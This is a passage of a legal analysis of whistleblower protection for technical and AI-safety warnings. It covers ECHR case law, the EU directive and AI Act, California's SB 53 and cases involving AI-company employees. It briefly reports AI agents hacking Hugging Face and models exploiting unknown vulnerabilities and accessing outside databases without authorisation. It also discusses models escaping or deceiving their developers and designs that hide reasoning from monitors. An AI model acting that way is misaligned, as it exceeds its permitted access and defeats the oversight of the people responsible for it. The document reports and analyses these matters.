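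### Halet v. Luxembourg

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights returned to the six criteria in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, an employee of an auditing firm, had given a journalist 14 tax returns and two covering letters belonging to the firm's multinational clients. The Luxembourg courts convicted him of breaching professional secrecy and fined him. The Grand Chamber held that the conviction violated Article 10.

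The government argued that only the balance between public interest and harm was in dispute, so the Grand Chamber's remarks on authenticity are general guidance. They are more favourable to employees than the tone of *Gawlik*. A whistleblower does not have to establish that the information is authentic when she reports it, and the judges quoted guidance that whistleblowers rarely "know the full picture". If she has diligently tried to check the information, a court may not refuse her protection solely because it later proved inaccurate.

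The Grand Chamber kept the duty to verify, although a French support group, Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, had pointed out that European Union law requires only reasonable grounds for belief. It wrote that whistleblowers must try to verify information, as far as possible, "before making it public". Those words might suggest a lighter duty for someone who goes to a prosecutor in confidence, but the judges did not draw that distinction and cited *Gawlik* as an example of a failure to verify. They repeated an earlier ruling that a person who passes on a mere rumour, without evidence, does not act in good faith.

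*Halet* protects a wider range of disclosures. The Grand Chamber noted that its earlier cases had protected disclosures about "shortcomings" in the care of old people and about "questionable" or "debatable" practices in the armed forces. All these words express value judgements. EU Law Analysis' *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023) notes that Halet won although he "did not report an illegal practice or a wrongdoing". He disclosed genuine documents, and the public could decide whether the tax arrangements were acceptable.

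### What the directive counts as information

Most employees in the European Union will rely on national laws that implement *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers. The directive defines "information" to include "reasonable suspicions". The information must be about actual or potential breaches that "occurred or are very likely to occur" in an organisation the person knows through work, or about attempts to conceal them. A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under the areas of EU law that the directive covers, or that defeats the purpose of those rules. The areas include product safety, public health, nuclear safety and data protection.

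Under this definition a reasonable suspicion counts as information, which settles for the EU the dispute that occupied British judges from *Geduld* to *Kilraine*. Recital 43, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the directive, extends protection to people who have no "positive evidence" but raise reasonable concerns or suspicions, and excludes "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay". The difference must lie in the reporter's grounds. An accountant who has seen two invoices with the same number has a reasonable suspicion even if she cannot prove fraud, whereas one who has only heard in the canteen that somebody is stealing has a rumour.

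To be protected by the directive, a person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it. Under recital 32, those grounds are assessed on "the information available" to her at the time, and an honest mistake does not remove her protection. Her motives are irrelevant, unlike under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. She may also report directly to the competent authority.

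Gawlik could not have used the directive, because Liechtenstein is not in the EU and his accusation concerned an ordinary crime. But a similar dispute could arise if a doctor reported an unsafe medical product, and the result might depend on what "available" means. If it means the information she had, she could rely on the electronic files. If it also covers information she could easily have obtained, she would come close to having a duty to verify. The first reading fits the protection for honest mistakes better, though a doctor who knows that a record is incomplete may still lack reasonable grounds for a conclusion that depends on what is missing.

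The definition is stricter about future breaches, which must be "very likely" to occur. In Britain, *Kraus* held that "likely" means more probable than not, and "very likely" should ordinarily mean more than that. For a past breach, the definition requires only a reasonable suspicion and sets no minimum probability. An employee who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that her company falsified a safety certificate last month may therefore be protected, depending on her reasons. A 40 per cent chance that it will falsify one next month would not meet the "very likely" test.

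The difference makes some sense, because an authority can investigate a past act, while a company may drop a bad plan before anyone breaks the law. It also means the directive helps least when a warning could prevent the breach.

The breach must be very likely, but the harm need not be. A factory may be legally required to fit a pressure valve even if an explosion is improbable, and a worker who reports that the valve is missing does not need to show that anyone will be hurt. A report about a small risk of a terrible accident can therefore be covered if a rule requires precautions against it. If no rule does, she has no breach to report, even if an accident is nearly certain.

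### The AI Act since August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the directive to reports that somebody has infringed the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most general AI models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025, but the protection did not start until 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Before then, the directive protected an employee only if her report fell within an area it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

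That date appears not to have changed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the protection was due. The regulation deferred two deadlines for "high-risk" systems, by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* on the legal information site euaiact.com. Article 87 is not a high-risk obligation, so that account gives no reason to think its date moved. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on schedule.

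The deferrals affect what an employee can report. Software that screens job applicants is one of the listed uses, and its developers now have until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. An engineer who finds in autumn 2026 that her company's product would not meet those requirements has not found a breach of them. She would have to show that the company is very likely to be in breach when the deadline arrives, which is hard while it still has a year to fix the product.

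Employees' protection also depends on how each country has written the directive into its own law. In a guide for potential whistleblowers written before the August date, Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be late in adding the AI Act. They cited a 2024 Commission report that found problems in several countries' laws, including in the range of breaches covered. They also thought it was unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This matters to researchers who work with systems before the public does.

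A technical judgement is most likely to fall under the directive when it concerns the AI Act's duties on companies that make general-purpose models. For models that the Act classes as having systemic risk, meaning a risk of very large-scale harm, CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists duties to assess and mitigate the risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. "Inadequate" is partly a value judgement, but the Act makes adequacy a legal standard, and a reasonable suspicion that the company fails to meet that standard is information under the directive. A forecast can support such a report if it shows that the company has failed to assess or reduce a risk that the Act requires it to address.

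The European Commission sets few requirements for using its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which is open to people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They may report "harmful practices or other violations" of the Act in any EU language, anonymously if they wish, and attach supporting documents. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is. Members of the public who use the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* have to identify themselves, name the country and describe the alleged infringement in detail.

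An insider can therefore begin with an incomplete account and add to it when officials ask. Koivula and Koch still advise reporters to focus on facts rather than opinions and to specify the rule they think the company has broken. The directive does not require this, since it covers reasonable suspicions, but officials can act faster on a report that names a duty and a document. Koivula and Koch also thought the strongest protection would probably come from reporting to a national authority, but Article 6(4) of the directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as those who use national channels.

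The directive does not cover a forecast of harm that involves no breach. Suppose a researcher estimates a 10 per cent chance that her employer's next model will escape human control, but accepts that the company has done everything the AI Act requires. However good her evidence, it is not information on breaches. She could try to argue that releasing the model would defeat the Act's purpose, which the directive also counts as a breach, but according to recital 42 this part of the definition is aimed at abusive practices that look lawful in form. An honest company that has met its duties and accepted a risk does not easily fit that description. An American federal employee could at least argue that she was reporting a substantial and specific danger, which doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule.

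Article 10 might help the researcher, since *Halet* shows that it can protect a disclosure that reveals no illegality. She would need a factual basis for the 10 per cent, which she had checked as far as she could. She would also be relying on a court that reviews what states and their judges have done, usually long after the dismissal. Gawlik waited more than six years for his judgment. A quicker answer would have to come from national parliaments. Article 2(2) of the directive allows member states to extend protection to areas the directive does not cover.

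## Warnings by AI employees since 2024, sorted by what they disclosed

The researcher with the 10 per cent estimate is invented, but people who build AI have published forecasts much like hers. Some resigned first, some stayed in their jobs, and others lost their jobs in disputes that they blame on their warnings. Whistleblower law matters most to those who were dismissed, since a worker who leaves by choice usually has no punishment to sue over. Their disclosures can be sorted into the five layers of the bridge inspector's letter: observation, inference, forecast, value judgement and recommendation.

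### Kokotajlo and the letter of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He told Vox that he had lost trust in its leaders to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work. This was a value judgement about the leaders that depended on a forecast about the technology.

OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He refused, although he thought he would lose shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the value of those shares at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

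In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They warned of harms ranging from misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. They recommended that companies stop forbidding criticism, set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and tolerate public disclosure of risks when other channels had failed. They described no test results or incidents. Their only checkable claim was that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", which anyone holding such an agreement could confirm.

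A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if it reveals no secrets, so it covers value judgements and gloomy forecasts. A confidentiality agreement covers the observations and test results that would support them. An employee bound only by confidentiality can say how likely she thinks a disaster is, but not what she saw that made her think so. Her warning will sound like opinion to outsiders, even if she has good evidence for it.

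The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws cover illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. This was broadly right about private employers in the United States. The federal standard of a "substantial and specific danger" does not require a broken rule, but it protects government employees, and statutes such as California's SB 53 came later. The argument is weaker in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because the health and safety category in section 43B does not require a breach of law. A British employee could in principle report a lawful danger if she chose a recipient the Act accepts.

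Closing the gap in American law would not have been enough to protect the letter itself. Its thirteen signatories named no model, defect or date, so nobody could judge the danger from it, as with Teresa Chambers's forecast of deaths. They were asking for permission to give a more specific warning later, and the letter is better read as an argument about the rules for warnings than as a disclosure of danger.

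### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He claimed on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before this decade is over (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). He also accused both companies of racing ahead without acting responsibly (The Straits Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*). Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct". Of the chance that AI kills everyone, he wrote, "I personally think it is >10 per cent within the next decade."

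Read literally, Coxon's sentence is an observation about what his colleagues predict. It fits Lord Justice Bowen's view that a state of mind is a fact. A survey of AI researchers could check the observation without settling whether the forecast is sound. Hubinger's reply confirmed it for one person, but his figure doesn't support Coxon's timing, because it covers the years to 2036 and Coxon was writing about the end of this decade. The accusation that companies were acting irresponsibly was a value judgement.

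Hubinger's lower limit of 10 per cent over ten years is equivalent to about 1.05 per cent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)), if the risk is the same every year. That is almost equal to the invented dam's 1 per cent annual chance of collapse, though the dam would kill a thousand people and Hubinger's disaster would kill everybody. A colleague could check the dam engineer's estimate against her flood records and the capacity of the spillway, but Hubinger offered his number as a personal view.

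The evidence that alarmed Coxon was already public. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published a report. Coxon called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. As the press reported it, his warning contained no confidential facts about Anthropic. He added an insider's conclusion and resigned over it.

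Coxon's warning drew a broader reaction in Washington than earlier statements by employees had, The Straits Times reported, including from politicians who seldom take part in debates about AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House, and senators from both parties called for new legislation. Some of them were also responding to OpenAI's disclosures about its agents.

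Anthropic did not dispute what either man said about the risk. A spokesperson said the company would continue to "aggressively test" its models for dangerous capabilities and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases. Nobody has reported that Anthropic retaliated against Coxon or Hubinger for their posts.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a public statement that was mainly a recommendation. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. A whistleblower claim based on that request alone would be like the bridge inspector sending "close the bridge to lorries" without the measurements.

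### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, did have measurements. He alleges that the Silicon Valley company dismissed him for warning that its humanoid robots were dangerous. He filed his complaint in the federal court for northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

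Gruendel tested how hard Figure's second model, the Figure 02, could strike. The measured impacts were "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", according to passages of the complaint quoted by Futurism. That measurement is an observation. His estimate that the force was more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull is an inference from it. According to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), he also reported that a malfunctioning robot had narrowly missed an employee when it punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep.

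He forecast from these facts that the robots could seriously injure Figure's employees and, once the company sold robots for home use, its customers. He judged the company's safety procedures inadequate. His written recommendations included keeping a certified emergency stop and updating the company's safety plan, according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case. The warning therefore had all five layers, each based on the one before.

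Gruendel's complaint most resembles the armour designer's in *Braga*. Both men pointed to a mismatch that others could check, and neither had to predict when somebody would be hurt. Gruendel compared the force of a robot's blow with what a human head can withstand.

Figure could still dispute the inference drawn from the measurements. Whether a blow breaks a skull depends on its force, the area it strikes and how long it lasts. The robot was moving at "super-human speed" in the tests, and the company might say that it would limit the speed in a home. In the month of the lawsuit, it announced that its robots had finished an 11-month deployment at a BMW plant, though work on an assembly line is little evidence of the risk to a child in a kitchen. These arguments would not refute the measurements, and Gruendel needs only a reasonable belief about what they show.

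He relies on two sections of California's Labor Code and on the state's version of the public-policy claim that New Jersey recognised in Grace Pierce's case. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who discloses information that he reasonably believes shows a violation of law. Section 98.6 protects complaints about working conditions, and presumes retaliation if the employer dismisses the worker within 90 days of the complaint, unless the employer rebuts this. Both sections suit the part of his warning about Figure's own staff, because employers must already by law keep their workers safe. The danger to future customers is harder to present as an existing violation, because the robots were not yet in their homes.

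He also alleges that Figure's executives presented a detailed safety plan to investors while raising money, then quietly scaled it back after the funding round closed. A court can compare the two versions of the plan without expert evidence on skull injuries. The employee's technical judgement in *Anastasiou* also mattered partly because it contradicted what executives had told investors.

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings. By his account, the company gave a "change in business direction" as the reason, although he had received a raise and a favourable review a few weeks before. A spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him "for poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods". Figure will have to reconcile the two explanations, though they are not necessarily inconsistent. It can cite his LinkedIn post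 of 30 June, which praised the team's "safety-forward approach", but that post was about a battery and does little to contradict what he said about impact forces. No court appears to have ruled on his claims.

### Kim v. xAI and the executive who opposed a launch

Devin Kim's lawsuit depends much more on a forecast. Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and soon held a leadership position. He sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026. According to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Kim says he repeatedly complained that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. His examples ranged from "fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction", and his main concern was the chatbot Grok.

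Kim's wording turns a forecast of harm into a forecast of illegality. A lawyer suing under a statute about violations of law has good reason to describe the complaints that way, whatever words Kim used at the time. But the violations were still in the future, which remains a difficulty. In Britain, "virtually guaranteed" would satisfy the requirement in *Kraus* that a breach be more probable than not, if Kim could show that he reasonably believed it. The same phrase would have helped Chambers little, because "almost surely" failed in that case for lack of supporting detail.

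Kim may have that detail. He alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, defied those directions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. If Kim can show which tests Ba refused and what they would have covered, he has observations to support his prediction. Discrimination would also be an easier example to defend than a weapon of mass destruction, because the law already forbids much discrimination and a chatbot can be tested for it now. A weapon of mass destruction requires a malicious user and many further steps.

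Kim says Ba dismissed him abruptly in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. That undelivered presentation may have been his fullest warning. Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against an employee because the employer believes he "may disclose" information, so his claim does not necessarily fail because he never gave the presentation, but he would have to prove what it contained. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

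OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. Her objection to the launch was a recommendation. It is unclear from public accounts whether her concerns about children were observations of harm or predictions of it. Her dispute with the company does not involve leaked facts.

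### The three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. According to the first reports, they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams noted that OpenAI had identified neither the organisation nor the information. Later accounts gave much more detail about the dispute but did not reveal what information the company meant.

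Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. At OpenAI, the three researchers raised concerns about new model designs that might improve performance but make the systems harder to understand or control. Their warning combined an inference about how such designs work with a forecast of their effects.

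In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal recommending that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide the reasoning. Balesni says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal himself. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs.

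On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. While investigating the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Balesni says the security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected source. Greenblatt denies it, and the three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

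They also say that they received no written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion article by Koch and two others that criticizes OpenAI. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake, through access she had asked OpenAI to remove nearly a year earlier, and reported it immediately.

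The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leaders on 8 October. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and they denied being the source for The Information's article (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns". It agreed with the researchers that the industry must commit to keeping models monitorable (full statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Press reports up to 12 October mention no lawsuit.

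Nobody outside the dispute can classify what the three allegedly shared, or say whether any of it was confidential. If they described a model's internal design, that was an observation, and a court would have to ask whether it tended to show a danger or was only a trade secret. If OpenAI objected to the August proposal, what they shared was largely a recommendation. Korbak's messages about the Hugging Face logs could have contained any of the five layers. As Wang describes it, she is accused of reading a message, not of passing one on, so the accusation involves no disclosure.

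OpenAI had made a similar accusation in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what the information was. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

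### Which warnings spread and which led to disputes

| Who warned | Audience | Layers in the warning, as reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Press | Forecast, value judgement | Resigned; OpenAI backed down over his shares |
| "Right to Warn" signatories, 2024 | Public | Forecast, recommendation, and an observation about contracts | No dismissal at issue |
| Gruendel, 2025 | Figure executives | All five | Dismissed; Figure cites poor performance |
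| Kim, 2025 | xAI management | Forecast, recommendation, and alleged facts about missing safeguards | Dismissed; no company account reported |
| OpenAI safety executive, 2026 | OpenAI | Recommendation; the rest is unclear | Dismissed; OpenAI cites discrimination |
| Coxon, 2026 | Public | Observation about colleagues' beliefs, forecast, value judgement | Resigned |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Public | Forecast | Still at Anthropic when he posted |
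| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, 2026 | OpenAI, outside researchers and the public | Inference, forecast, recommendation; the allegedly shared material is unknown | Dismissed; OpenAI cites handling of sensitive information |

The warnings that reached the most people were mainly forecasts and value judgements. Disputes over dismissal have tended to involve particular internal facts. In one of the two clearest examples, Gruendel says that Figure punished him for reporting such facts. In the other, OpenAI says that it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling them, and the researchers say that the real reason was their safety advocacy.

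Kim's case fits the pattern poorly, because the complaint he emphasises is a prediction. The case of the OpenAI executive also fits poorly. She opposed a launch, and OpenAI accused her of something unrelated to her handling of information. Kokotajlo's case is another exception, because the agreement he refused would have restricted criticism whether or not it revealed a secret, which means OpenAI had been willing to penalise opinion alone.

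Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans", according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a newsletter post by thezvi that collected the researchers' public statements. Hubinger gave the same figure with a time limit. Balesni lost his job and Hubinger, as far as anyone has reported, did not. This suggests that the number alone was not enough to get someone fired, but the two men had different employers, and Balesni had also been pressing OpenAI to rule out certain model designs.

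Confidentiality explains part of the pattern. A researcher can publish a probability without revealing a document, so her employer has no leak to investigate. If she adds the test result that makes the probability credible, she has a stronger claim to be disclosing information, but she also gives her employer a possible breach of policy to cite. The stated reason for a dismissal is therefore weak evidence of the motive. An employer that disliked her forecast would find it much easier to defend a dismissal for mishandling documents, and an employer responding to a real leak would give the same reason.

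Journalists and lawyers also influence which cases become known. Journalists can easily report a short sentence about human extinction, while a dismissed employee's lawyer looks for measurements, dates and broken rules because these strengthen a claim under the statutes. A researcher whose manager quietly moved her to another project after a gloomy forecast would not appear in these accounts. Ortho similarly took Grace Pierce off its loperamide project, and the public learned of it because she sued.

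## California's SB 53 and the federal AI whistleblower bill: danger as the thing reported

Before 2026, a Californian who warned that an AI product was dangerous usually had to present the warning as a report of illegality, as Devin Kim did, because section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects reports of broken laws. Since January 2026, a state law known as SB 53 has also protected reports of danger by some employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A bill in Congress would create a similar right across the United States. Both texts use the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the federal employees' whistleblower statute, though SB 53 words it as "specific and substantial". Each adds a condition that the federal employees' statute doesn't have. SB 53 requires the danger to come from a catastrophic risk, and the bill requires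 the company to have responded badly to the danger.

### "Reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its whistleblower protection in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing information if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it shows either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or that the developer has violated the act's transparency rules. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem, so a post on X would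 not qualify.

"Reasonable cause to believe" is also the test for reports of violations under section 1102.5. It depends on the employee's grounds when she speaks, so a forecast need not come true. But she must have reasonable cause to believe something about the information she discloses, so the wording is closer to Britain's section 43B than to the American federal test. A researcher who writes to the Attorney General only that the next model will be catastrophic, without including her test results, may therefore have disclosed too little.

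Under SB 53, the danger must be one that the developer's activities "pose", in the present tense. An unreleased model can meet this test, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and storing a model as well as using and deploying it. By contrast, the judges who ruled against Grace Pierce thought there was no risk while loperamide was still awaiting human trials. A warning about a much larger model that the company plans to train next year is harder to fit under SB 53, although an employee could argue that the preparations count as an activity.

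### A material risk, not a probable harm

The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a foundation model "will materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

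- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The word "will" in the definition describes what might happen and does not require the harm to be probable. A risk can be material even if the harm is unlikely. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent can therefore meet the definition, although that chance would be too low for the British and EU tests for a future breach of law.

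The act sets no percentage at which a risk becomes "material". In ordinary usage a risk is material if a sensible person would take it into account, and most people would do so for a 1 per cent chance of a thousand deaths. The requirement that a risk be "foreseeable" should exclude dangers that nobody can yet describe, but it is becoming easier to meet. Ziosi (2026) noted in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, that models had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. An employee who predicts another such incident can now point to earlier ones.

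The numerical thresholds favour rare disasters over frequent smaller harms. Suppose one model has a 95 per cent chance of causing an incident that kills 40 people, and another has a 1 per cent chance of causing one that kills 1,000:

- First model: 0.95 × 40 = 38 expected deaths
- Second model: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 expected deaths

The first model is nearly four times as dangerous by this measure, but only the second can pose a catastrophic risk under the act, because 40 deaths fall below the act's threshold however probable they are. The judges in Teresa Chambers's case favored warnings of probable, imminent harm. SB 53 starts with the size of the harm, and it would cover a warning like the engineer's if it were about an AI model instead of a dam.

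The phrase "single incident" excludes harms that accumulate across separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in separate conversations, no one incident would have more than 50 victims. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the act's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". The list of three model behaviours also excludes some forecasts of very large harms, such as a prediction by an AI company's economist that its models will put millions of people out of work.

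### What the word "danger" adds

A catastrophic risk is already material and threatens more than 50 people, so it is unclear what an employee must add to show a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from it. An employer could argue that the phrase brings in the federal case law, so that a court should also weigh how likely and how imminent the harm is. The bill's history gives that argument some support. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, an earlier version protected an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a critical risk", with no mention of danger, and lawmakers presumably added the reference to danger for a reason.

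The employee can answer that a strict test of likelihood would defeat the definition, because it would exclude risks that are "foreseeable and material" but not probable and imminent. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a California court applying a California statute does not have to follow the Federal Circuit. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the clause as covering "activities posing a catastrophic risk" and leaves out the danger phrase. The omission is weak evidence of what a judge would do, but it shows that the phrase can easily be read as adding little.

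The most sensible reading is that "specific" requires the employee to identify the model, the capability and how it could cause harm, while "substantial" is nearly always satisfied once 50 lives are at stake. This gives the added words some effect without raising the required risk from material to probable. It would still exclude a warning that AI in general may end badly.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal channel with a looser test. A covered employee may use it if she "believes in good faith" that the information "indicates" a danger or a violation. Good faith requires only sincerity, so an honest hunch qualifies, and the company must send her monthly updates on its investigation. The ban on retaliation still protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If she reports a sincere but poorly supported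 forecast, she may not have a claim if her managers identify her and retaliate.

### When the forecast supports a violation

The second kind of protected information, a violation of the transparency rules, does not depend on danger. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, and how it will reduce the risk. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra security for any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. If a researcher concludes from evaluations that a new model can do this, and the company releases it without the extra security, she can report that the company broke its promise. Her conclusion about the model is still an expert judgement that colleagues may dispute, but she does not have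 to estimate how many people will die.

The rules also forbid a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. A researcher's estimate can help prove that a statement was false or misleading, as Anastasiou's 30 per cent figure did at Western Union. If a company publishes that the risk from a model is negligible when its own assessment team put it at 5 per cent, the researcher can report the contradiction. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A company whose senior scientists honestly disagreed with the 5 per cent estimate could probably rely on this defence, so a dispute between experts will seldom be a violation in itself.

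Employees outside the covered group can use section 1102.5 to report violations of these rules, but not a danger that breaks none of them. Protection for a software engineer who is not responsible for safety therefore depends on the company's framework being detailed enough that dangerous conduct would violate it. A vague framework leaves employees with fewer violations to report, and it also protects the company from the Attorney General, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

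### The late amendments

Several amendments in the final weeks made it harder to base a report on a forecast. The California Assembly's committee analysis of September 2025 lists the defence for good-faith statements among them. Another amendment limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Under the enacted text, a model's escape from its developer's control is a reportable incident only if the model kills or injures somebody, or if it deceived the developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model escapes without harming or deceiving anyone, the company breaks no rule by not reporting it, and an employee who thinks the next escape will be worse must rely on the danger clause.

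The same analysis records that lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press article, reported that the changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Anthropic and the bill's sponsors (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) still supported it after the amendments. A later analysis for the California Legislature described the result as "enhanced whistleblower protections".

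Both descriptions are accurate. The sponsors were comparing the act with the previous law, which gave private employees in California no comparable right to report a lawful catastrophic risk, and the critics were comparing it with earlier drafts.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports that the office has reviewed, which will provide the first official figures on how employees use the act. The summary will count disclosures to the state but not retaliation lawsuits. Gruendel and Kim could not have relied on the new sections, because both were dismissed in September 2025, before the sections took effect.

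### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would apply to almost any employer and cover contractors and former employees. It would protect a person who gives regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor "information regarding" an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", or conduct she reasonably believes to be one.

| | SB 53, section 1107.1 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
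|---|---|---|
| What the information must concern | A danger posed by the developer's activities, or a breach of the act's transparency rules | A security lapse, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a danger |
| Belief | "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses it | Reasonable belief that the conduct constitutes it |
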